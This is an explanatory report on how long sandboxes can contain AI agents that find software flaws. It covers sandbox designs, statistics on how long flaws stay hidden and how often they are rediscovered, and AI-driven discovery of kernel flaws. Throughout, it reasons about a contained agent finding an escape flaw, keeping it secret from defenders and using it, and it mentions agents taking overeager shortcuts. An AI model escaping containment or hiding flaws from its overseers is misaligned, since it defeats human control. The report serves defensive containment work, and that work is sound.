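# How long AI containment stays secure when the contained agents can find software flaws

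## What containment depends on and how its security can run out

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, write and execute programs, and open files and web pages to carry out a task. Containment is the software and settings meant to keep such an agent from affecting anything outside the environment its operator gave it. That environment is usually a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer where code can run without reaching other programs, other people's data or the wider network. Sandboxes are older than AI agents. Cloud companies use them to run many customers' code on the same machines, and much of the software that now contains agents comes from cloud computing.

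*Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that evaluators use sandboxes to see what an agent will attempt without letting it do real damage. Companies also use sandboxes in ordinary products, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives one developer's reasons. Anthropic at first protected users of its coding agent, Claude Code, by asking them to approve its riskier actions. Users approved roughly 93% of the requests, and they paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. Training the model and automatically screening its actions both help, but they affect only what an agent tends to do. One such screen catches about 83% of overeager actions before they execute. A sandbox instead limits what the agent can do, and the limit is the same whether the trouble starts with a careless user, hidden instructions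 on a hostile web page, or the agent's own choice of a shortcut.

A trusted boundary also lets people relax their other controls. After Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox, permission requests fell by 84%. This is more convenient, but a sandbox failure does more harm when fewer people are watching each step. Anthropic also observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways around a restriction.

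### Three kinds of sandbox

The kernel is the core program of an operating system. It controls memory, disks, the network and the rest of the hardware, so anyone who controls the kernel controls the machine. Other programs use the hardware by sending the kernel requests, known as system calls. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel the agent's code makes system calls to and how much other code it can reach.

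A container runs the agent's code directly on the host machine's kernel. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) explains that the code has direct access to some of the kernel's functions, and the container provides security by denying access to others. Containers start quickly and add little overhead, but their security depends on every kernel function left open. All the containers on a machine share the same kernel, so a kernel bug in one is, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts it, "a bug in all of them". Some products reduce the code's access to the host kernel. gVisor, which Anthropic uses when Claude runs code in its chat service, places a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. This second kernel handles most requests itself and passes few of them on.

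A general-purpose virtual machine imitates a whole computer. The agent's code runs on its own guest kernel, and processor features keep the guest apart from the host. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, imitates disks, network cards and other devices for the guest. An agent could take complete control of the guest kernel and still be inside the virtual machine. Anthropic designed its desktop product Claude Cowork with this in mind. Two of the six isolation mechanisms around its virtual machine sit outside the guest kernel and would survive such a takeover. From the guest kernel, the agent can mainly attack the monitor, and a general-purpose monitor is large because it has to imitate so many devices. QEMU, a widely used one, has more than 1.4 million lines of code.

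The third kind, often called a microVM, keeps the separate guest kernel but removes most of the devices. According to *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), Amazon built its microVM, also called Firecracker, because it ran many customers' code on shared hardware and could accept neither the high overhead of traditional virtual machines nor the weaker security of containers. Firecracker's monitor has about 50,000 lines of code, 96% fewer than QEMU. Amazon's engineers left out USB, displays, speakers and microphones because the programs they planned to run didn't need them. According to *SideKernel* (2026), the major commercial platforms that host sandboxes for AI agents, including E2B and Vercel Sandbox, now use Firecracker.

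Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, roughly measured these differences by running the same small data-processing program in five sandbox products on one server and counting how many distinct kinds of system call reached the host's kernel. The plain container produced 62, gVisor 41, and the three microVMs between 8 and 25. These counts are a fair guide to how exposed the host is, but they don't directly measure how many flaws the exposed code contains.

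Settings can also undo much of a design's advantage. In the same paper's check of 14 kernel functions with a history of serious flaws, gVisor left 5 reachable and the Firecracker product left 7. The other two microVM products, in their default set-up, left 11 and 12, about as many as the plain container, which left 11. The label "microVM" is therefore a weak guide to how many of these functions a product leaves reachable.

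### From a flaw to an escape

A latent flaw is a security flaw that is present in software in use but not publicly known. A flaw that someone has found but kept secret is still latent. A known flaw is one that is public, whether or not a given machine has the fix. An operator can deal with a known flaw by installing an update. A latent flaw has no update to install, so the operator can only expose less code, add layers of containment, or try to find the flaw first. Latent flaws therefore limit how long even a perfectly maintained sandbox can be trusted. In AISI's tests of agents against containers, every successful breakout used a flaw that was already public, so a diligent operator could have closed those routes.

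Most flaws of either sort do not let a program out of its sandbox. Some only crash a program or reveal a detail of the host, such as how much memory it has. An escape flaw is one that, alone or with others, would let a program leave its sandbox. The number of flaws needed depends on the sandbox's layers. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns operators who let agents run generated code that one kernel flaw can be enough when the kernel is shared. According to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, a flaw in the host's kernel generally leads to an escape from a microVM only if the monitor also has a flaw. Operators can also combine the designs. AISI runs its test containers inside a hardened virtual machine, so that an agent that escapes the container is still confined. Even a flaw that an agent can reach may not lead to a working attack, because other protections around the same code may prevent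 its use.

Containment can also fail without any flaw in the sandbox software. An operator may give a container more privileges than it needs, or allow network traffic to a service that can do more than the operator realized. Anthropic's engineers concluded from their own products that the weakest layer is usually the one a company builds itself, since components such as gVisor had faced well-resourced attackers for years before agents existed. Estimates based on mature software are therefore closer to an upper limit on how long a sandbox will stay secure than to a forecast, because its newer parts may well fail before its best-tested ones.

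### Why CVE counts do not measure hidden flaws

Security teams refer to known flaws by their number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, the catalogue holds one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability. Latent flaws are by definition missing from it, so the number of records doesn't measure how many flaws remain, though it is tempting to assume that software with many known flaws must have many more.

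CVE counts depend partly on a project's policy for assigning the numbers. The developers of Linux, the kernel under most cloud servers, assign their own, and the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* page describes a deliberately cautious practice. Because almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, the team gives a number to any bug fix it identifies as a potential security issue, normally only once the fix exists. Many of these CVEs are irrelevant to any particular machine, and some fixes that deserve a number never get one. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 3,500 CVEs for the Linux kernel over the 24 months to May 2026, and 11 for the five sandbox engines combined. The kernel's size and its numbering policy each explain some of that gap, but the totals alone don't show how much. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of flaws in cryptographic software, declined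 to use CVE counts as an absolute measure because they may reflect a vendor's reporting habits better than its security.

The number of recorded CVEs also depends on how hard people have looked for flaws. One of the five engines had no CVEs at all, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov refused to rank it. Its developers had not run the usual kind of automated bug-hunting and no academic group had studied it, so the zero reflected "the absence of a finding". More CVEs can likewise reflect more security work. Within about four months in 2026, two of the three microVM engines gained public records of flaws that could contribute to an escape. Andronchik and Lokhmakov suggest that one of these engines may have entered a period of active disclosure, which would mean that the amount of searching had changed more than the code had.

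CVE publication dates are also a misleading guide to when flaws were fixed. For four recent gVisor flaws, a fixed version was available between 165 and 458 days before the CVE became public. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that maintains the National Vulnerability Database, reported that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025. NIST no longer tries to analyse every submission. More software, more searching and more willingness to report would all increase submissions, so the rise doesn't show how many flaws are left.

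### The hazard rate

A better starting point is how quickly hidden flaws are found. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that somebody finds a flaw that is still hidden. Suppose a sandbox contains ten hidden flaws, each with a 10% chance of being found in any given year. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that all ten stay hidden for the year is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one is found is about 65%. In general, for *n* flaws with a yearly chance *p* each, the chance of at least one discovery within a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

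If an attacker needs only one flaw, security depends on how soon the first of the ten is found. At this rate, any given flaw has a 50% chance of staying hidden for about six and a half years, but there is a 50% chance that at least one of the ten will be found within eight months.

Two of the simplifications in this example matter a good deal. The first is that the flaws are discovered independently. If all ten are variations on the same programming mistake, an insight that exposes one may expose the rest. In the extreme case, all ten are found together or not at all, and the chance of any discovery falls to 10%. The second is that one flaw is enough for an escape. If an escape needs one flaw in each of two independent layers, and each layer has ten, the chance of finding at least one in each within the year is 65% of 65%, or about 42%. If each layer had only one flaw, the chance would be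 1%, so extra layers give far more protection when each has very few flaws.

It also matters who finds a flaw first, because the maintainers can fix it, while the contained agent may be able to use it to escape. Historical figures combine discoveries by everyone who was looking, so they don't directly measure the hazard from one agent in one sandbox.

The hazard rate depends as much on the searcher as on the code. If the sandbox and its ten flaws stay the same, but the agent inside searches ten times as effectively as the searchers behind the original 10% figure, the point of even odds moves from eight months to about 24 days. An audit of the sandbox would still return the same result as before.

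Developers have begun to act on this. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it now required stronger sandboxes for work that runs model-generated code. It cited a recent security incident and its models' growing skill at cyberattack. Schneier endorsed the conclusion in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is no longer enough to contain a modern agent with such skills.

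How long, then, can an unchanged sandbox hold an agent that keeps getting better at finding flaws? One way to express the answer is as an assurance lifespan, the time for which the probability that containment has been broken stays below a stated limit. Estimating it takes five quantities:

- Code lifetime is the time from a flaw's introduction into the code to its fix, and it indicates how slowly flaws came to light under older methods of search.
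- The collision rate is the share of flaws found by one party that another party finds independently within a stated period, and it bears on whether defenders are likely to come across the flaw an agent would use.
- The discovery rate is the number of distinct, confirmed flaws that a search yields per day or per dollar, and it shows how far agents have outpaced the searchers behind the historical record.
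- Depletion is a fall in the number of findable flaws because maintainers fix them faster than new ones appear, and it could make escape harder even as agents improve.
- The patch gap is the time from a flaw's becoming public to the fix running on a given machine, and for as long as it lasts an agent can use the flaw without having to discover anything.

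## How long flaws stay hidden in mature software

The example of ten hidden flaws assumed that each had a 10% chance of discovery in a year. Two studies offer measured figures instead, but they cover different periods of a flaw's life. Code lifetime runs from the flaw's introduction to its fix, while life expectancy after private discovery runs from when some party finds the flaw and keeps it secret until it becomes public.

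Suppose a programmer introduces a flaw in 2004, a private team finds it in 2010, and an outside researcher reports it in 2016, and the maintainers fix it immediately. The flaw's code lifetime is twelve years, and its life after private discovery is six years. Life expectancy after private discovery indicates how long an agent could keep using an escape flaw it had found but not reported.

### How long secret flaws stay secret

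The best-known estimate of how long flaws stay hidden once somebody holds them in secret comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research organization. The study used records of 207 exploits (code that takes advantage of one or more flaws) dating from 2002 to 2016. The exploits belonged to a private group that the study calls BUSBY to keep it anonymous. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products.

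For each exploit, three analysts noted when BUSBY had found the flaw. Each analyst then spent 30 to 45 minutes searching public databases, mailing lists and the web for signs that an outsider had disclosed it. They counted a flaw as public even if a developer had described it as an ordinary bug and missed its importance for security. If an exploit needed several flaws, they counted the exploit as public if any one of them had been disclosed.

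On average, BUSBY's flaws lasted 6.9 years from private discovery to public disclosure. A quarter became public within about a year and a half and half within about five years, while a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. At the rates of that period, if an agent found such a flaw and kept quiet about it, the flaw would have had even odds of still being secret five years later.

These figures depend on how Ablon and Bogart handled flaws that were still secret when their data ended in March 2016. They had usable dates for 127 flaws, of which 63 had become public and 64 had not. Averaging the 63 alone would give about 2.3 years, going by the study's year-by-year counts. That is far too low, because the flaws that last longest are the most likely to be left out. Statisticians call the other 64 observations censored, meaning that each flaw's minimum lifetime is known but its full lifetime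 is not.

The study used the Kaplan-Meier estimate, a method common in medical research that counts a censored flaw only for as long as it was under observation. In the first year after discovery, 127 flaws were at risk of becoming public. Of these, 26 became public and 5 reached the end of the study, which gave an estimated 79% chance of staying non-public for a year. Of the 96 flaws that went into a second year, 10 became public and 7 reached the end of the study, so about 89% of those at risk lasted that year too. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 71% chance of lasting two years. Repeating this step for every later year gives a survival curve.

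The curve is much more reliable at its start than at its end. Only three flaws were still under observation after nine years, and the upper quartile of nine and a half years depends on the disclosure of one of them. The curve also stops at about 20% rather than reaching zero, because some flaws outlasted the study. To calculate an average, Ablon and Bogart had to extend the curve with a formula, and they chose one with a constant hazard rate.

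### Testing a constant hazard

If a flaw's hazard rate is the same every year, its average life is one divided by that rate, so an average life of 6.9 years corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.145 a year. Dividing the 63 disclosures by the total time the flaws were observed, roughly 435 years, gives the same rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.113 to 0.186. At a constant rate of 0.145, the chance that a flaw becomes public within *t* years is 1 − e<sup>−0.145*t*</sup>.

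The formula fits the quartiles of the survival curve fairly well. It predicts that a quarter of the flaws become public within 2.0 years, half within 4.8 and three-quarters within 9.6, compared with 1.5, 5.1 and 9.5 years on the curve.

The formula fits the first year less well. It predicts that 13.5% of flaws become public within a year, but the same records also produce the study's most quoted yearly figure, 5.7%, which the study presents as a collision rate, and a figure of 21% from the year-by-year counts.

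| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 5.7% | The share of BUSBY's whole stockpile that became public in a typical calendar window of one year |
| 13.5% | The share of secret flaws that a constant hazard of 0.145 predicts will become public in any one year |
| 21% | The estimated share of flaws that became public in the first year after BUSBY found them |

Ablon explained how the 5.7% was calculated in a conference talk titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, like the study. The analysts divided the 14 years into one-year windows. At the end of each window, they calculated the share of the stockpile that had become public and removed those flaws, then added new finds during the next window. The 5.7% is the median of the yearly shares.

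Much of the gap between 5.7% and 13.5% comes from which flaws were counted. The stockpile included flaws in software whose makers no longer issued fixes, flaws that a rewrite of the code had removed, and flaws whose status was uncertain, but the lifetime estimate excluded all of these. In a typical window, only a little over half of the stockpile's flaws were still secret in maintained software or became public during the window. Applying the 13.5% to that portion alone would give about 7% of the whole stockpile.

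Two other features of the method lower the figure further. A flaw that BUSBY found late in a window had only weeks to become public before the first count. The median also gives little weight to unusually bad years, and the yearly shares varied widely (standard deviation 6.8 percentage points). For a flaw in software that people still maintain and search, 0.145 is therefore a better starting point than 5.7%.

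The 21% reflects a weakness in the formula, which Ablon and Bogart acknowledged tends to overestimate survival in the first two years. Their counts imply a hazard of about 0.23 in the first year and about 0.11 from then on. They judged that they had too little data to show that the hazard really differed between years. Still, a falling hazard is what one would expect if some flaws were much easier to find than others, since the easy ones would become public early and leave the hard ones behind. If so, a constant hazard of 0.145 understates the chance of disclosure soon after a private discovery and overstates it later.

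### One unusual collection

All of these numbers come from one group's files. Clary (2017) called the dataset "small and potentially idiosyncratic" in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an article on how the US government decides which flaws to disclose. Ablon and Bogart wrote that their results apply only to similar collections of exploits. Later work at RAND on how long such exploits remain useful also ran into problems with the number and quality of public sources.

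The records suggest that how long a flaw stays secret depends partly on who found it and how, though nine cases can't prove much. BUSBY had bought the flaws behind nine of its exploits from outsiders. Code revisions removed two of these flaws, and the other seven became public after less than a year and a half on average. A skilled team that audits code by hand may find flaws that few others would come across.

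The records also lacked 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share. Most were presumably still secret, so their absence would tend to make the estimated lifetimes too short.

Only small parts of the collection bear directly on sandboxes. An agent inside a sandbox is already running code on the machine. Exploits that need this kind of access had an estimated life expectancy of 7.6 years, compared with 5.1 years for those that work remotely, but the difference was not statistically significant. Five exploits targeted virtual machines or the software that runs them. Two had become public by 2016, including one that BUSBY itself had deliberately disclosed. This is at most a hint that flaws relevant to containment stay secret at least as long as others.

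Code changes can also remove flaws by accident. Revisions removed 21 of the 207 without any public sign that they were security flaws, and several exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that they lost more exploits to code changes than to rediscovery. Operators get these accidental repairs if they move to each new release of a sandbox, but not if they freeze a tested version and install only announced security fixes, because nobody has identified the repairs as security fixes.

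### Code lifetimes in eleven projects

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured how long vulnerabilities remained in the code of 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++. Two of them, the Linux kernel and the virtual machine monitor QEMU, matter directly for containment.

Code lifetime is hard to measure because it depends on when a flaw entered the code. Projects keep a dated record of every change, and researchers can often identify the change that fixed a flaw, but the change that introduced it is much harder to identify. Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated the date of introduction by working back from the fix. They looked up when each line that the fix removed was last changed, and did the same for the lines around code that it added. They averaged those dates, giving more weight to past changes that came up more often.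 If a fix led back to three lines last changed in 2008 and one last changed in 2012, the estimated date of introduction would be 2009.

The researchers checked this method on 1,171 flaws that project maintainers or others had already traced to their introduction. It overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days, which is small compared with lifetimes of several years. An earlier method, which used the most recent candidate date, underestimated the average by almost a year. The new method was unreliable for individual flaws, with a standard deviation in its errors of more than 900 days. The researchers therefore reported only averages over at least 20 flaws, where the errors largely cancel out.

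One study matched 5,914 flaws to their fixes and obtained lifetimes for 5,436 of them. The average lifetime was about 1,500 days, or just over four years. Linux, Firefox and Chromium supplied about three-quarters of the matched flaws, so they dominate that average. Weighting each project equally raises it to 5.3 years.

| Project | What it is | Average lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
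|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | Web browser | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| FFmpeg | Audio and video software | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Firefox | Web browser | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux | Operating system kernel | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| QEMU | Virtual machine monitor | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Wireshark | Network traffic analyser | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Apache httpd | Web server | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| PostgreSQL | Database | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| OpenSSL | Encryption library | 7.1 | 6.9 |
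| PHP | Programming language | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| tcpdump | Network traffic recorder | 8.7 | 8.9 |

Across all the projects, the lifetimes closely followed an exponential distribution, as they would if a remaining flaw's chance of being fixed in a given period didn't depend on its age. The fit was good up to about 5,000 days (nearly 14 years), which covers 98% of the flaws. A tenth of the flaws were fixed within about six months and half within about three years, while another tenth lasted more than nine and a half years.

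In the three projects with the most data, the type of programming error made no significant difference to how long a flaw lasted. Ablon and Bogart likewise found no significant effect of the type of flaw, the platform, or whether the source code was public, although their sample was small enough that it could have missed a real effect. Neither study gives an operator a way to predict which remaining flaws will stay hidden longest.

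### Fuzzers and old flaws

In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer tests software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs and checking for errors. Modern fuzzers came into wide use on open-source projects around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues reasoned that fuzzers should first raise the average lifetime of fixed flaws, by clearing out a backlog of old ones, and then lower it, by catching new flaws soon after their introduction.

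To test this, the researchers split Linux flaws fixed between 2011 and 2020 into memory-handling errors, which fuzzers are especially good at finding, and all other flaws. The lifetimes of the two groups followed much the same trend, with no sign of the expected rise and fall.

The history of very old flaws suggests that this is because each improvement in the tools reaches flaws that earlier tools missed. Among flaws whose introduction had been traced, four of the five longest-lived were in Linux. All four were memory errors that had lasted more than 13 years. A fuzzer had found two of them in a part of the kernel that people had been fuzzing for years. That work had produced one batch of flaws in 2017 and another in 2019, and a separate team using a different technique then found more in versions that others had already fuzzed extensively.

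Fuzzing was still useful, since the main Linux fuzzer had led to fixes for more than 3,000 bugs. Most of those bugs never received a CVE number, so the study did not include them. The comparison also covers only one project, but it shows that a kernel can still have memory errors more than a decade old after several years of heavy automated testing.

### Why found flaws are a poor guide to the rest

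Secret flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, while the average code lifetime was only about four. Code lifetime ought to be the longer of the two, because a flaw has to enter the code before anyone can find it in secret. The studies looked at different software and different kinds of flaw, which may account for some of the difference. They also differed in which flaws they could measure. Ablon and Bogart had a list of flaws that the public did not know about, so they could include how long each had stayed secret. Alexopoulos and colleagues could measure only flaws that somebody had found and fixed, because nobody has a list of the others.

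In the BUSBY data, counting only the flaws that had become public would have cut the average from 6.9 years to about 2.3. Estimates of code lifetimes should also be too low, though the error might be larger or smaller.

How long flaws last also depends on the age of the code, since a flaw can't be older than the code that contains it. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average lifetime of fixed flaws rose by about 43 days with each calendar year. In the four projects where they made the comparison, this average closely followed the average age of the code. A project's flaws may therefore have a short average lifetime because its code is young or frequently rewritten, however skilled the people searching it are.

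Converting the Linux average of 4.7 years into a hazard gives about 0.21 a year, but that describes only the flaws that people found. The hazard for the flaws still in Linux could be much lower. Even the BUSBY figure has a version of this problem, because every flaw in that collection had been found by at least one human team.

The flaws that searchers find can differ greatly from the ones that remain. Suppose a program starts with 100 flaws and gains no new ones. Fifty are easy to find, with a 30% chance of discovery each year, and the other fifty are hard, with a 2% chance. Searchers find about 16 flaws in the first year, nearly all of them easy. In the eleventh year they find only about one, which makes the program look almost clean. Yet about 42 of the original flaws were still there at the start of that year, and all but one or two were hard to find.

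### What a long clean record is worth

In 2026, AI models began to find flaws that had been in mature software for decades. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for putting security first. Until then, OpenBSD's long record of use and review would have seemed a good reason to trust the flawed code.

How strongly a clean record suggests that no flaw remains depends on how likely earlier searches were to find one if it was there. A flaw with a 30% chance of discovery each year has less than one chance in 10,000 of staying hidden for 27 years, so by then an operator can be confident that no particular flaw of this kind remains. A flaw with a 2% yearly chance of discovery has a 58% chance of staying hidden that long, so 27 clean years are only weak evidence against it.

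There is some evidence that code becomes safer as it ages. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerable code was younger on average than the rest of the code, and that in some projects, including Chromium, the gap had widened. They suggested that the oldest parts of a project may eventually become mostly free of flaws. Ablon and Bogart, however, suggested that flaws may stay hidden for a long time because people have stopped looking for them. Alexopoulos and colleagues doubted that people search old code and even older code very differently. Neither study recorded where people had looked, so neither could establish whether the oldest code has fewer flaws or is just searched less.

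The OpenBSD flaw shows that a flaw can survive to an old age in code that has had plenty of attention. It is a single case, though, and does not show that old code is generally unsafe. Even at the hazards measured above, a few flaws in a large body of software would reach that age. A flaw that is hard for people to find may be easy for a different kind of searcher, in which case the years it has survived offer little protection.

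All the hazards measured here reflect searches by people using manual review, code-analysis tools and fuzzers, because BUSBY's flaws became public between 2002 and 2016 and the trends in code lifetimes run to 2020. Operators can use these hazards to estimate roughly how long human researchers would take to disclose a flaw that an agent had already found in secret, but not how long the agent would take to find one.

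## How often separate searchers find the same flaw

A contained agent that finds an escape flaw can rely on it only until somebody else finds the same flaw and the maintainers fix it. The collision rate indicates how likely that is. It is the share of flaws found by one party that another party also finds within a stated period. If defenders would find 90% of the flaws an agent has found within a few months, most of those flaws would soon be useless against an updated sandbox, whereas at a rate of 2% nearly all of them would remain unknown to the defenders.

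The flaws that two searchers share can be a large fraction of one searcher's total and a small fraction of the other's. Suppose an agent finds 10 flaws and the maintainers find 200, with 8 in common. The maintainers have found 80% of the agent's flaws, but the agent has found only 4% of theirs. Containment depends on the share of the agent's flaws that the maintainers have found, and on how many flaws the agent holds. If the maintainers have an independent 80% chance of finding each flaw, the chance that they miss at least one of *k* flaws is 1 − 0.8<sup>*k*</sup>. That is 20% for a single flaw, 49% for three and 89% for ten. An escape that needs two flaws is easier to stop, because fixing either one is enough. At the same 80% rate, the chance that the maintainers miss both flaws in a given pair is only 4%.

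### Two estimates from 2017

Most of the older figures come from an argument about whether intelligence agencies should keep software flaws secret. Doing so leaves the public exposed, and the danger depends on how likely a rival is to find the same flaw. RAND's study of the BUSBY exploits put the collision rate at 5.7% a year, which suggests that the danger is small. A few months later, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) put it at 12.7%.

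The study used the bug records of four open-source projects and included mainly flaws of high or critical severity. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it before it became public. A flaw with eleven duplicate reports counted the same as a flaw with one.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
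| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Real collisions were hard to distinguish from other duplicates. In the first version of the study, the rates for Chrome and Firefox were about three percentage points higher than in the revised version, partly because the researchers had trusted the labels in Chrome's bug tracker. The revised count left out duplicates that arose when Google's automated testing system reported the same bug twice or when one person reported a bug repeatedly. It kept cases where Google's fuzzers and an outsider had found the same flaw, even with similar tools, because attackers can use those tools too.

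The records also miss many collisions. Once a flaw is public, nobody gains much by reporting it again, and criminals who find a flaw don't report it. Even the well-known Heartbleed collision is missing. Two teams found this serious OpenSSL flaw within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. Including this collision would have raised OpenSSL's count from two to three.

### Why the two estimates are closer than they look

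The studies counted different kinds of flaws. BUSBY covers flaws that a skilled team found and thought worth turning into exploits. The bug trackers hold whatever anyone reported, including fuzzer output, so they probably contain more flaws that are easy to find.

The studies also counted different events as collisions. A BUSBY flaw had to become public to count, whereas in *Taking Stock* a second private report to the developer was enough. Neither count would include a second group that found a flaw and kept it secret.

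The figures also cover different periods. RAND's 5.7% covers a year, whereas the bug trackers could record a second finder only until the flaw became public, usually when a fix came out. One person connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that this could take as little as seven days in open-source projects. Herr and colleagues described their figures as annual rates, but second finders had much less than a year to report many of the flaws.

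RAND's 5.7% is also too low for maintained software. As the previous section explained, the same records imply that about 13.5% of secret flaws in such software become public each year. That is slightly more than 12.7%, so most of the apparent dispute over the yearly rate comes from how the studies counted.

A constant rediscovery rate of 13.5% a year works out to about 1.2% in the first month, but in the bug trackers, 6.9% of Chrome flaws and 13.9% of Android flaws had a second finder within a month of the first report. Those early rediscoveries made up more than 60% of the total in each project. Among Chrome's 195 rediscovered flaws, the largest group had a second report within a week, and only 10 took more than six months to get one.

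Some of this early concentration is an artefact. If developers fix a flaw after three weeks, nobody can report it in the fourth month, so late collisions are missing from the data. The Android dates also show only the calendar month. Only 20 of the 77 second reports came in the same month as the first, so "within a month" must include reports from the following month.

Still, collisions plausibly really do come in bursts, because a new technique or a newly popular target can send several people to the same code at once. Herr and colleagues suggested that Chrome's relatively open bug tracker might draw attention to similar bugs. If collisions do come in bursts, someone else is most likely to find an agent's flaw soon after the agent does, and a flaw that stays secret for the first few months may stay secret for a long time. The BUSBY records showed a similar pattern, with more disclosures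 in the first year than a constant hazard predicts.

The lower end of the human range is probably the better guide for sandboxes. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two tiers. Escape flaws would usually be among the severe ones. An earlier simulation by researchers working with HackerOne, a similar company, gave 9% for immature software and under 1% for hardened software. OpenSSL's 3.5% fits that pattern, but it is based on only two cases out of 57, so the true rate could be from under 1% to about 12%.

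### Larger samples from two browsers

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) covers a larger set of reports, with 25,358 on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 on Firefox from 2012 to 2022. The reports include flaws of every severity. The paper separates flaws in stable releases, which the public uses, from flaws found only in development releases, which mostly testers use.

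| Release | Outside reporters | Average days to fix | Flaws with a second finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 1,297 | 81 | 8.6% |
| Chromium, development | 198 | 12 | 4.3% |
| Firefox, stable | 413 | 74 | 9.3% |
| Firefox, development | 285 | 103 | 12.4% |

Chromium's stable releases had more than six times as many outside reporters as its development releases, but only about twice the collision rate. Firefox's stable releases had about 45% more outside reporters than its development releases, but a lower collision rate. Atefi and colleagues took this as a sign that flaws in stable releases are harder to find.

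The time to fix complicates the comparison. Developers were fastest to fix the group with the lowest rate and slowest to fix the group with the highest. Four groups are too few to prove a connection, but a longer wait does give a second finder more time. Chromium's development flaws reached 4.3% in an average of 12 days, despite having far fewer outside reporters. That is about three times the stable rate per day, which supports the researchers' conclusion, though part of the difference may be because collisions tend to come early.

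A collision rate means little without the length of time it covers, and it also depends on who is searching. Atefi and colleagues found significant differences among the types of flaws that outside researchers reported, the companies' own teams found, and attackers used. Two researchers hunting for rewards may find the same flaw more often than a researcher and an attacker do. An agent trying to escape a sandbox might likewise concentrate on flaws that few reward hunters look for.

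### Duplicate reports in 2026

AI tools have made duplicate bug reports a daily nuisance for Linux developers. In The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, Christopher Robinson, chief security architect of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated that roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates because of AI.

Robinson's 30% is a share of reports and the 12.7% from 2017 is a share of flaws, so the two aren't directly comparable. If 30 out of 100 reports are duplicates, the reports describe 70 distinct flaws. If each duplicate concerns a different flaw, 30 of the 70 have a second finder, or 43%. If ten flaws have three duplicates each, only 10 of the 70 do, or 14%. The better comparison is with the share of duplicate reports in the browser data, which was 15% for Chromium and 21% for Firefox. Robinson's estimate is rough and concerns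 different software, but it suggests a real increase over those levels, though a smaller one than the jump from 12.7% to 30%.

Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, blamed the duplication on "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*. Some reports described bugs that developers had fixed a week or a month earlier. The 2017 study would not have counted these as collisions, because it stopped counting once a flaw was public.

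Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* explains that people sent these reports to a private list, where they couldn't see what others had submitted. This means they probably weren't copying one another. But if they used the same model on the same code, their searches were not statistically independent. Torvalds concluded that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret".

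If separate searchers found the same flaws whichever model they used, that would help containment, because defenders could expect to find whatever a contained agent found. The case for this is strongest for models that anyone can use. A developer may run an agent in a sandbox months before outsiders have access to a model of the same strength, and during that time fewer people can repeat the agent's search.

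A hint about a flaw can also lead a second searcher to it. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security*, described fixing a flaw in a widely used piece of web software. Within minutes of proposing the fix in public, he saw strangers testing his own web server for the same flaw. He then found that his agents could work out how to exploit it from only a rough idea of the bug. When two reports of a flaw arrive close together, one finder may therefore have heard about the other's work. A contained agent that can read public discussions might also be able to locate a flaw from a vague mention of it.

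### The overlap in OpenAI's Linux search

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) provides the best recent figures. In a single search of part of the Linux kernel, agents running an unreleased model confirmed 948 distinct flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Such flaws matter most for containers, which share the host's kernel, although a well-configured container would block access to some of them.

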